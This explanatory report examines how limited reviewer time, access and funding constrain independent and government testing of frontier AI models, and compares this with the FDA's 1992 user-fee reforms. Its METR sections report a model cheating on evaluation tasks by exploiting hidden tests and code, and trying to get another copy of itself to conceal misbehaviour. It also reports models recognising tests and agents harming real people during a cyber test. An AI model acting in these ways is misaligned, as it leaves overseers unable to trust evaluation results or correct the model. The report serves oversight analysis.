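# Limited reviewer attention as a constraint on oversight institutions

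## Independent testers of frontier AI models

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, do most of the safety testing themselves. A few outside organisations repeat part of the work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has one of the fullest public records. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022. Apollo Research and EquiStamp do related work, and some governments run their own testing institutes. Private testers can test a model before its public release, which is called a pre-deployment evaluation, only if the company invites them, and they cannot make the company wait for the results.

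That default rule makes a shortage of reviewers hard to see. When firms need approval before they can sell a product, a shortage creates a queue. AI models don't have to queue, so the shortage instead reduces coverage (the share of models that get any real outside review) and review depth (the hours reviewers spend on each model).

### How often models arrive, and how many get an outside test

METR publishes written reports on individual models, usually with the developer's cooperation. It also publishes 50 percent time horizons. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The dates below are METR's publication dates, and a model may have been released some weeks earlier. They come from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists the reports, and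 its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which logs the time horizons up to May 2026.

| Date | Written report | Time-horizon figure only |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | |
| 12 February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 (no company involvement) | |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | |
| 5 March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (no company involvement) | |
| 4 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
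| 16 April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | |
| 27 June 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen models (no company involvement) | |
| 20 July 2025 | | Grok-4 |
| 6–7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 30 September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 19 December 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 3–4 February 2026 | | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
| 20 February 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex |
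| 10–15 April 2026 | | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 May 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | |

OpenAI released seven numbered versions, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, between early August 2025 and late June 2026. That is a new number about every eight weeks over 323 days. METR wrote reports on models from three of the seven (GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.6), published only a time horizon for models from another three, and had neither for GPT-5.5. It also listed Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time-horizon figure, explaining that with "limited capacity" it may measure a model late or skip it. If four developers each kept to OpenAI's pace, a new version would arrive about every two weeks, which is roughly how long METR needs for one time-horizon measurement.

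The number of written reports fell from nine in 2025 to two in 2026. Part of the decline was a choice rather than a result of overload, because METR shifted effort in 2026 to periodic assessments of whole companies, which it considers more promising than a test at each launch.

A count of new models also depends on what is treated as a single unit for review. In its system card (the safety document that accompanies a launch), OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and treats all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. METR's report covers Sol. GPT-5.6, which went on general release in July 2026, therefore adds either one or three models to that month's count, depending on who is counting.

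### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to what it called trusted partners on 26 June 2026, as Research & Development World reported, and METR published its evaluation the same day. According to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*, the general release came on 9 July, thirteen days after METR's findings became public.

METR (2026) had fairly generous access by the standards of the field. It received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, both through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. METR's staff could read the raw chain of thought, the working text the model generates before answering. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex agent software, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and information about incidents inside the company.

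METR did not publish how many days or staff hours the work took, or how many transcripts (step-by-step logs of a model's runs) people read, but its time-horizon page describes its general method, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first get the model working on a small set of practice tasks and choose the software that gives it tools. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff start again. Language models, keyword searches and people then flag runs in which the model may have gained its score illegitimately. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs, and the team rescores them.

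With Sol, the checking of flagged runs decided the result. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, in place of solving the task. Sol's detected rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard ReAct agent software. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then had three ways to count such runs:

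| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The test METR spent its own hours on did not settle the question, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

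Reviewer time is the binding constraint when adding more of it would improve the outcome with every other limit unchanged. With more hours to read Sol's transcripts, reviewers would have separated honest runs from cheating ones more reliably. They could not have supplied the missing data on long tasks, because several of the most informative tasks have no runs left once the cheating runs are excluded. To get that data, METR needed harder tasks with fewer loopholes, and people to write them months earlier.

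The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these attempts and shared them. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught that model to evade the monitoring. METR calls this possibility "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems and testers can't get it through an API, however many outputs they read.

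### Days instead of weeks

Other testers describe worse terms. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one API endpoint with other testers and reached its request cap before they could finish a large evaluation. Axios attributes the shorter windows to unnamed testers and does not say which models they meant, so the report is evidence that the problem exists but not of how widespread it is. A tester with only a few days cannot complete a process that, by METR's figures, takes at least one to two weeks.

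The number of runs a tester can collect is roughly the permitted rate multiplied by the time available, so a higher rate cap can make up for a shorter window. But a higher cap does not give reviewers more time to read those runs. Ten reviewers working eight-hour days have 240 hours in a three-day window and 800 in a ten-day one. By setting the window, the company therefore limits how much human attention its model can get, even from a tester with staff to spare.

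Money also limits the testers. Larger tests use more computing power, and some test material is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a test. In this case the main constraint is money, and extra reviewers would not help until someone paid for the material.

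### Why a more capable model takes more hours

Task length accounts for much of the effort of testing. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. It also found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

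As AI models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) grow, testers need more expert time to measure how hard new tasks are. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For a suite with 20 tasks at the top of its range and three successful attempts at each, this would take 120 expert hours if those tasks were two hours long and 2,400 if they were 40 hours long, not counting failed attempts. METR avoids some of this work by using expert estimates for tasks that lack reliable human times, but the estimates are less accurate. The work is done once per suite rather than once per model, so it would be a small burden if a suite lasted for years. But with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a suite whose hardest tasks are eight times longer than current models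 can manage would last only three doublings, or about eleven months.

When a test suite runs out of hard tasks, analysts must also spend time on decisions that once hardly mattered. In March 2026, a METR note on modelling assumptions explained that results depend more on choices in the analysis as the suite saturates (METR, 2026). Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on older ones. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements of time horizons above 16 hours. Other testers also have trouble with saturated benchmarks. Amin Karbasi of Cisco, which built its own benchmark because it lacked a good one, told Axios that when every model scores 95 percent, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

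When models cheat on tests, human reviewers have more to read. The hours they need are roughly the number of runs multiplied by the share flagged, the hours needed to read one run, and the number of readers per run. In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 runs, if 5 percent are flagged and two people each spend half an hour on every flagged run, the review takes 50 hours. If 15 percent are flagged and the longer logs take an hour each to read, it takes 300 hours. More capable models tend to increase both the flagged share and the reading time, because they can find more holes in a test and their longer tasks leave longer logs.

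Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested, adds to testers' work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI has described the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The 96 percent figure does not by itself mean that the model behaved better than it would have elsewhere, since a model can note the possibility of a test and carry on as usual. But testers now need to follow a clean result with a second inquiry into whether the behaviour would hold outside the test. They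 also need to make tests harder to recognise, which takes realistic data and tool responses, because small inconsistencies can give a test away. Both tasks require skill, and more hours help, though nobody can say how many would be enough.

Containment also takes up testers' time. After agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people in the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and put several teams on security work. It resumed most testing around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

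AI could in principle supply some of the missing hours, and METR already uses language models to flag suspicious runs. So far, though, models have done poorly at the harder parts of the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, but much of a tester's work is interpreting results that a computer can't check.

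### Hiring

If the hours per model are rising, testers need more people, but Barnes says she cannot find them. An article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) (roughly, "Even $500,000 a year can't fill the jobs"), relayed an August interview with Business Insider in which she called talent, not money, the field's biggest bottleneck. METR then had 35 staff. Barnes wanted a team many times larger and said that METR could raise the funds for one. A METR advert for research staff, copied on the job board Jobera (2026), gave a pay range of $285,548 to $503,116.

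METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters at about the same time and covering March to June, is more optimistic. It credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for a run of hires, including researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. The two accounts can both be true. Many people may apply while few can design a 40-hour task or judge whether a model's reasoning is misleading, and METR has reason to emphasise successful hires when reporting to donors. Neither account gives the number of unfilled posts or how long they stayed empty, which would show how hard it was to hire.

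Outside observers agree with Barnes. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that people across the emerging audit field worry that too few have the right skills. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some people in the field, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". If that is right, METR is short of skilled people rather than money, the reverse of EquiStamp's position with its zero-days. Higher pay at one tester may then mostly draw staff from another.

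### Voluntary access as the deeper limit

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He said that short windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream of this problem". A tester that may not be invited back will find it hard to insist on three more weeks or its own endpoint. On this view, the shortage of attention results partly from the companies' control over access, and a right of access would relieve it without additional staff.

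Much evidence supports him. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies, and it worked on Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR understood that review to be a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions because of it. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Even the deepest access so far has come with similar terms. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions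 protected information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to take the reasoning largely on trust, and they would have to even if METR had twice as many reviewers.

Chan's explanation works less well for models that are already public. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 had all been released when METR listed them as lacking a time horizon. METR didn't need the companies' goodwill to measure them, just as it needed no company involvement for its 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models. It cited its own limited capacity, though the saturated task suite may also explain some of the gaps, since METR publishes only estimates it can stand behind.

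Autumn 2026 provided something close to a direct test of this constraint, because one company greatly expanded access while the supply of testers stayed about the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Once a company grants this kind of access, skilled staff time very quickly becomes the binding constraint. METR had 35 staff in August, so about a sixth of the organisation was working inside one developer. The same arrangement at four developers would take 24 people and leave 11 for everything else, including designing new tests.

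Chan is probably right about the terms of a pre-release test, and right that hiring more staff would not let testers see what a company has redacted. Coverage of public models and deep work inside companies depend more on staff. Staff would matter even more if testing moved earlier, as Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues it should. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Testers would then need access for months at a time, which no company has to give them.

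Legislators have begun working to make independent testing mandatory. Irwin reports that a Massachusetts bill would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, and would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies. For five developers with one model each, that schedule would require about fifteen evaluations a year. METR published nine model reports in 2025, its busiest year, and most were narrower than the evaluations the bill describes. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill that takes the shortage of auditors into account. Jacobs says it would build up independent auditing capacity over a transition period, during which the government would do some of the work.

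## Government bodies that test AI models

The US government has a small body that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISSI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name in 2026; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its closest counterparts abroad are the UK AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office.

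### Staff, money and legal powers

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Money for about 20 technical posts (estimate) | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, test models, require a recall and impose fines |
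| Models tested | OpenAI and Anthropic models since 2024, later those of other developers, some Chinese models | More than 30 by the end of 2025 | May test where documents fall short or a systemic risk needs investigation |
| Results published | Model reports stopped in 2026 | Regular reports | No general duty to publish test results |

The $10 million figure for CAISI's budget comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, which put the allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That figure is a maximum. Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of it for the centre, according to the 2026 appropriations statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 total at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal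 technology fund, but the loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years.

Everyone involved seems to think the centre needs more money. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre. IFP estimates that carrying out all the centre's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan would cost at least $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

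Under IFP's cost model, the $10 million appropriation would pay for about 22 people, 19 or 20 of them technical. In the model, a technical post costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, plus 10 percent for further overhead and, on top of that, 10 percent for contractors and 8 percent for computing.

The British AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff, and it still publishes regularly. In July 2026, its researchers reported finding cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. But developers give it models voluntarily, and it can't block a release. In the House of Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds noted that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review (Westminster Brief has the exchange). The institute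 could not have stopped Grok's release, whether or not its tests covered that danger.

The AI Office is the only one of the three with legal powers over developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model and report serious incidents. The Office can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, test the model through an API or with the source code, or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As adopted, the Act allowed the Commission, from 2 August 2026, to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

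Even in the EU, though, a developer does not have to wait for approval and, as with private testers, can release the model unless somebody acts to stop it. The AI Office's headcount also overstates its review capacity, because only one of its units specialises in AI safety, so the Office could easily have the right to see far more material than its technical staff have time to read.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

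The United States has chosen a voluntary route. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the government would examine such models:

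1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
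3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together.

The order also provides that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, and the public release may come later. If the public release followed thirteen days later, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, officials given the full 30 days would have the model 43 days before the general public.

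An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note to clients, some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the final figure as a likely compromise between officials worried about national security and others worried about slowing the industry. The number came out of a negotiation, and there is no sign that anyone based it on how long a test takes.

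Section 3 of the order gives CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, no role of its own. The order's closest link to the centre is its requirement that the agencies consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer when Axios' *AI+ Government* asked about this.

The agencies apparently finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. The secrecy has some justification, since a public cyber benchmark would help developers train to the test. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing how many models the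 NSA has designated or how thoroughly it examined them.

### What 30 days allows

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, or 168 working hours for each reviewer. In IFP's budget for a fully funded centre, about a quarter of the spending on its main programmes goes to running evaluations and monitoring the field. The rest pays for building tests, writing standards and sharing results. If CAISSI divided 20 technical staff the same way, about five would run evaluations and monitor the field.

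| Models arriving on the same day | Hours per model, 5 testers | Hours per model, 20 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 840 | 3,360 |
| 2 | 420 | 1,680 |
| 3 | 280 | 1,120 |
| 5 | 168 | 672 |

The five-person team can examine one model reasonably well but struggles with three. If the flagged runs alone take 300 hours to read, as they could for a model that often cheats, the team does not have time to finish even that reading. Moving all 20 people onto testing would solve the problem for a month, but no one would be writing the harder tests needed for the next models.

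A longer window would have helped mainly when several models arrived at once. Suppose four developers keep to OpenAI's pace, so that a model arrives every two weeks. Five testers then have 400 hours per model on average, whether the window is 30 days or 90. The longer window only raises the number of models under review at any one time from about two to about six. But if three models arrived together and no others followed for six weeks, a 90-day window would let the team use all six weeks and give each model 400 hours. A 30-day window would cut that to 280 hours and leave the testers with no pre-release work in the last two weeks.

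Computing power may also run short. Under IFP's assumptions, a $10 million budget leaves roughly $680,000 a year for computing, or about $26,000 for each of 26 models. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can underestimate a model's cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Developers could help by giving testers free use of their models, as some do for METR.

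These calculations apply to a team of CAISSI's size, and the NSA, which has the leading role under the order, may be able to assign many more people. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources technical work such as benchmarking will have. The report also warned that the review might be too short to identify risks. The order gives the NSA's testers no power to extend the review beyond 30 days.

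### Washington before London

In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

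Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. As recently as June, a British minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

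On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, though neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, Reuters story in The Straits Times, 2026). In December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggests that access had resumed.

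Whether testing in sequence wastes time depends on the release date. Suppose a developer has fixed a model's release for 30 days from now. Two governments that start testing at once each get 30 days, but if one goes first and takes the full period, the other gets none. The developer could postpone the release to allow a second round of tests, but neither government's testing body can make it do so.

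Ten British testers would have about 1,680 working hours between them in a 30-day window. If they spend the window waiting for a model, they can still build new tests or examine models already in public use. But they lose that time for testing the model before its release, so any fault they find in it later will already have reached users.

Sequential testing does have advantages. If the first team shares its results, the second can skip settled questions and concentrate on strange results. Two teams testing at the same time may repeat each other's work, and may compete for the same capped API endpoint, as private testers do. Security is also an argument for letting American agencies go first when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because each extra copy or account is another possible leak.

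The first advantage disappears if the team that tests first can't share its findings, and the American benchmark is classified. The security case supports a short head start for patching better than it supports making the British wait for a complete review. On balance, the September arrangement probably lost more testing time than it saved, because it delayed the British institute, which has by far the larger known staff of specialist testers. The two countries had also already found a better way of working. In about July 2026, the British institute and the American centre published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

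### Authority and leadership

In September, the UK institute had the staff to test Mythos 5.1 but did not have access to the model, so more reviewers would not have helped. Its access depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as it turned out, of a foreign government. A legal right of access like the EU's would help, but it might not be enough if the company's home government objected.

In the United States, the civilian testing centre, CAISSI, has no power over developers, but the White House has exercised considerable power over them. In June, days after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, an episode the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the August framework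 is voluntary in name only, and after the June ban developers may well agree. Officials can therefore restrict a model without a finished evaluation, but CAISSI cannot act on the evaluations it completes by restricting a model itself.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since acted as director while doing his own job. Engineers can run tests without a permanent director, but someone has to recruit staff, negotiate access with companies and argue for the centre when other agencies divide up the work. The centre has lost other staff too, but the directorship is the cheapest of its shortages to fix, since appointing someone needs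 almost no money and no new law.

### The dispute over CAISSI's independence

The White House recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, two anonymous former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics told the AP that this could politicise judgements on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House might alter or mute findings out of deference to the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

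The best evidence for their worry is that the centre's reports on AI models have stopped. CAISSI, under its earlier name, published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining the unit in, and on 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. By November the centre had still not resumed publishing model reports.

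Some work still becomes public. The Kimi K3 assessment came out through the British institute, and on 24 November the centre asked for public comment on draft guidance about evaluating how much AI adds to what people can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Guidance on method is useful, but a hospital or a bank can't learn from it whether a particular model is safe to use. Outsiders also can't detect that a finding has been softened if they never see the original.

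Supporters of closer ties between CAISSI and the White House argue that the centre has little to lose. It was an obscure division of a measurement agency, with a tiny budget and no role in the main order on testing frontier models. Officials who have the president's attention might win it a formal role and perhaps more funding. This is plausible because the agencies that did get roles in June were all closer to national security policy, and a White House that relies on the centre's tests has a reason to defend its budget.

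The new reporting line has not yet brought the centre more money. The $27 million request predates the change, and the allocation the Associated Press reported in November was still $10 million. Congress decides the amount, and some of its members value the centre for the public reports it no longer issues. The centre gained White House backing by keeping quiet, but it could lose support in Congress as a result.

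Britain's AI Security Institute is also due to sit close to the head of government, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to a minister's statement to Parliament reported by Computer Weekly. The institute has never been independent of ministers, yet it has published unwelcome findings about leading models. Its openness has limits, though, and in September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The comparison is only partial, but it suggests that a testing body can work near the centre of power if it remains free to publish. A written rule letting CAISSI release results without White House clearance, except for dangerous technical detail, would address much of the critics' case and leave the informal reporting line in place.

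## The US drug approval backlog and the 1992 user-fee law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people, then submits an application with evidence that the drug is safe, that it works and that the factory can make it reliably. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, whereas an AI developer can release a model while outside testers are still working on it. The FDA had too few reviewers in the 1980s and early 1990s, so applications waited in a queue.

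### The queue in 1992

In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review each application. The agency seldom met that limit, and Congress set no penalty for missing it, according to Olson (2002). By 1992 the average review took more than three times that long, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association.

The FDA's 1995 performance report to Congress gives the number of applications awaiting review on 1 October 1992, the month the user-fee law passed. The biologics in the first row are medicines made from living material, such as vaccines.

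| Type of application | Overdue | Pending, not yet overdue | Arrivals in fiscal 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs and biologics | 56 | 201 | 96 |
| New uses of approved products | 66 | 58 | 100 |
| Manufacturing changes | 573 | 571 | 1,248 |

In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number of items in the queue divided by the number arriving each year, a result known as Little's law. With 257 applications for new products pending and 96 arriving in a year, the wait is about 2.7 years, close to Olson's average of two and a half years for 1980 to 1992. The same calculation gives about eleven months for manufacturing changes, which need less review. Biotechnology firms feared much longer waits. In 1993 BioWorld cited an estimate that, without the new law, the FDA might have needed up to 13 years to process the biotech applications it already had.

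In 1992, the FDA had the equivalent of 1,277 full-time staff reviewing drugs and biologics. In its 2005 white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, the agency blames chronic understaffing for the delays and adds that it couldn't afford computers for all its reviewers. Olson also blames excessive caution. Congress can punish officials who approve a harmful drug, while the patients who suffer from a delay are much harder to see. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues also describe this imbalance in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* (2004). The companies caused some of the delay too. In *FDA Drug Approval* (1995), Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributed about a fifth of the time before approval to the FDA waiting for companies to answer or resubmit.

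AIDS activists complained that patients abroad got new drugs sooner, a delay critics called the "drug lag". Companies complained that their patents were running down while they waited for approval. By the FDA's figures, only 8 percent of new drugs went on sale first in the United States in the years before the 1992 law. The lag closed quickly, at least compared with Britain. In 1994, when the FDA was still hiring, its median approval time for drugs with new active ingredients was 18 months, while the GAO found that Britain's was 30.

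### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Drug companies had opposed user fees, but they supported the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), mainly because the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, offered review deadlines in return. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993, and companies also paid annual fees for their factories and for products already on sale. The law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara (1992) told its clients that the FDA expected to raise $300 million to $330 million over five years and would hire 600 people.

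Congress wanted the fees to add to public money rather than replace it. To collect them, the FDA had to keep spending at least as much of its appropriation on drug review as it had in fiscal 1992, adjusted for inflation. It could spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs, not on generic drugs, medical devices, food, or safety monitoring after approval. The law expired after five years, so the agency would have to return to Congress with its record to have the fees renewed.

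The deadlines themselves were in letters to Congress that accompanied the law. FDA's *Appendix A* lists them year by year, and the 1997 renewal added the last row of this table:

| Applications received in fiscal year | Share the FDA should act on in time | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 55% | 12 months |
| 1995 | 70% | 12 months |
| 1996 | 80% | 12 months |
| 1997 | 90% | 12 months standard, 6 months priority |
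| 2002 | 90% | 10 months standard, 6 months priority |

The rising targets gave the agency time to recruit and train. Pink Sheet's *FDA User Fee Legislation Set for Senate Labor & Human Resources Hearing* reported that Kessler had also pledged to act within 24 months on every overdue new drug application. If a company submitted a major amendment during the last three months of a review, the FDA got three more months.

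To "act" on an application, the FDA had to complete a full review and send the company a letter that approved the drug, turned it down, or listed problems to fix. Berndt and colleagues compare the process to academic publishing, where an editor may answer on time with a request to revise and resubmit.

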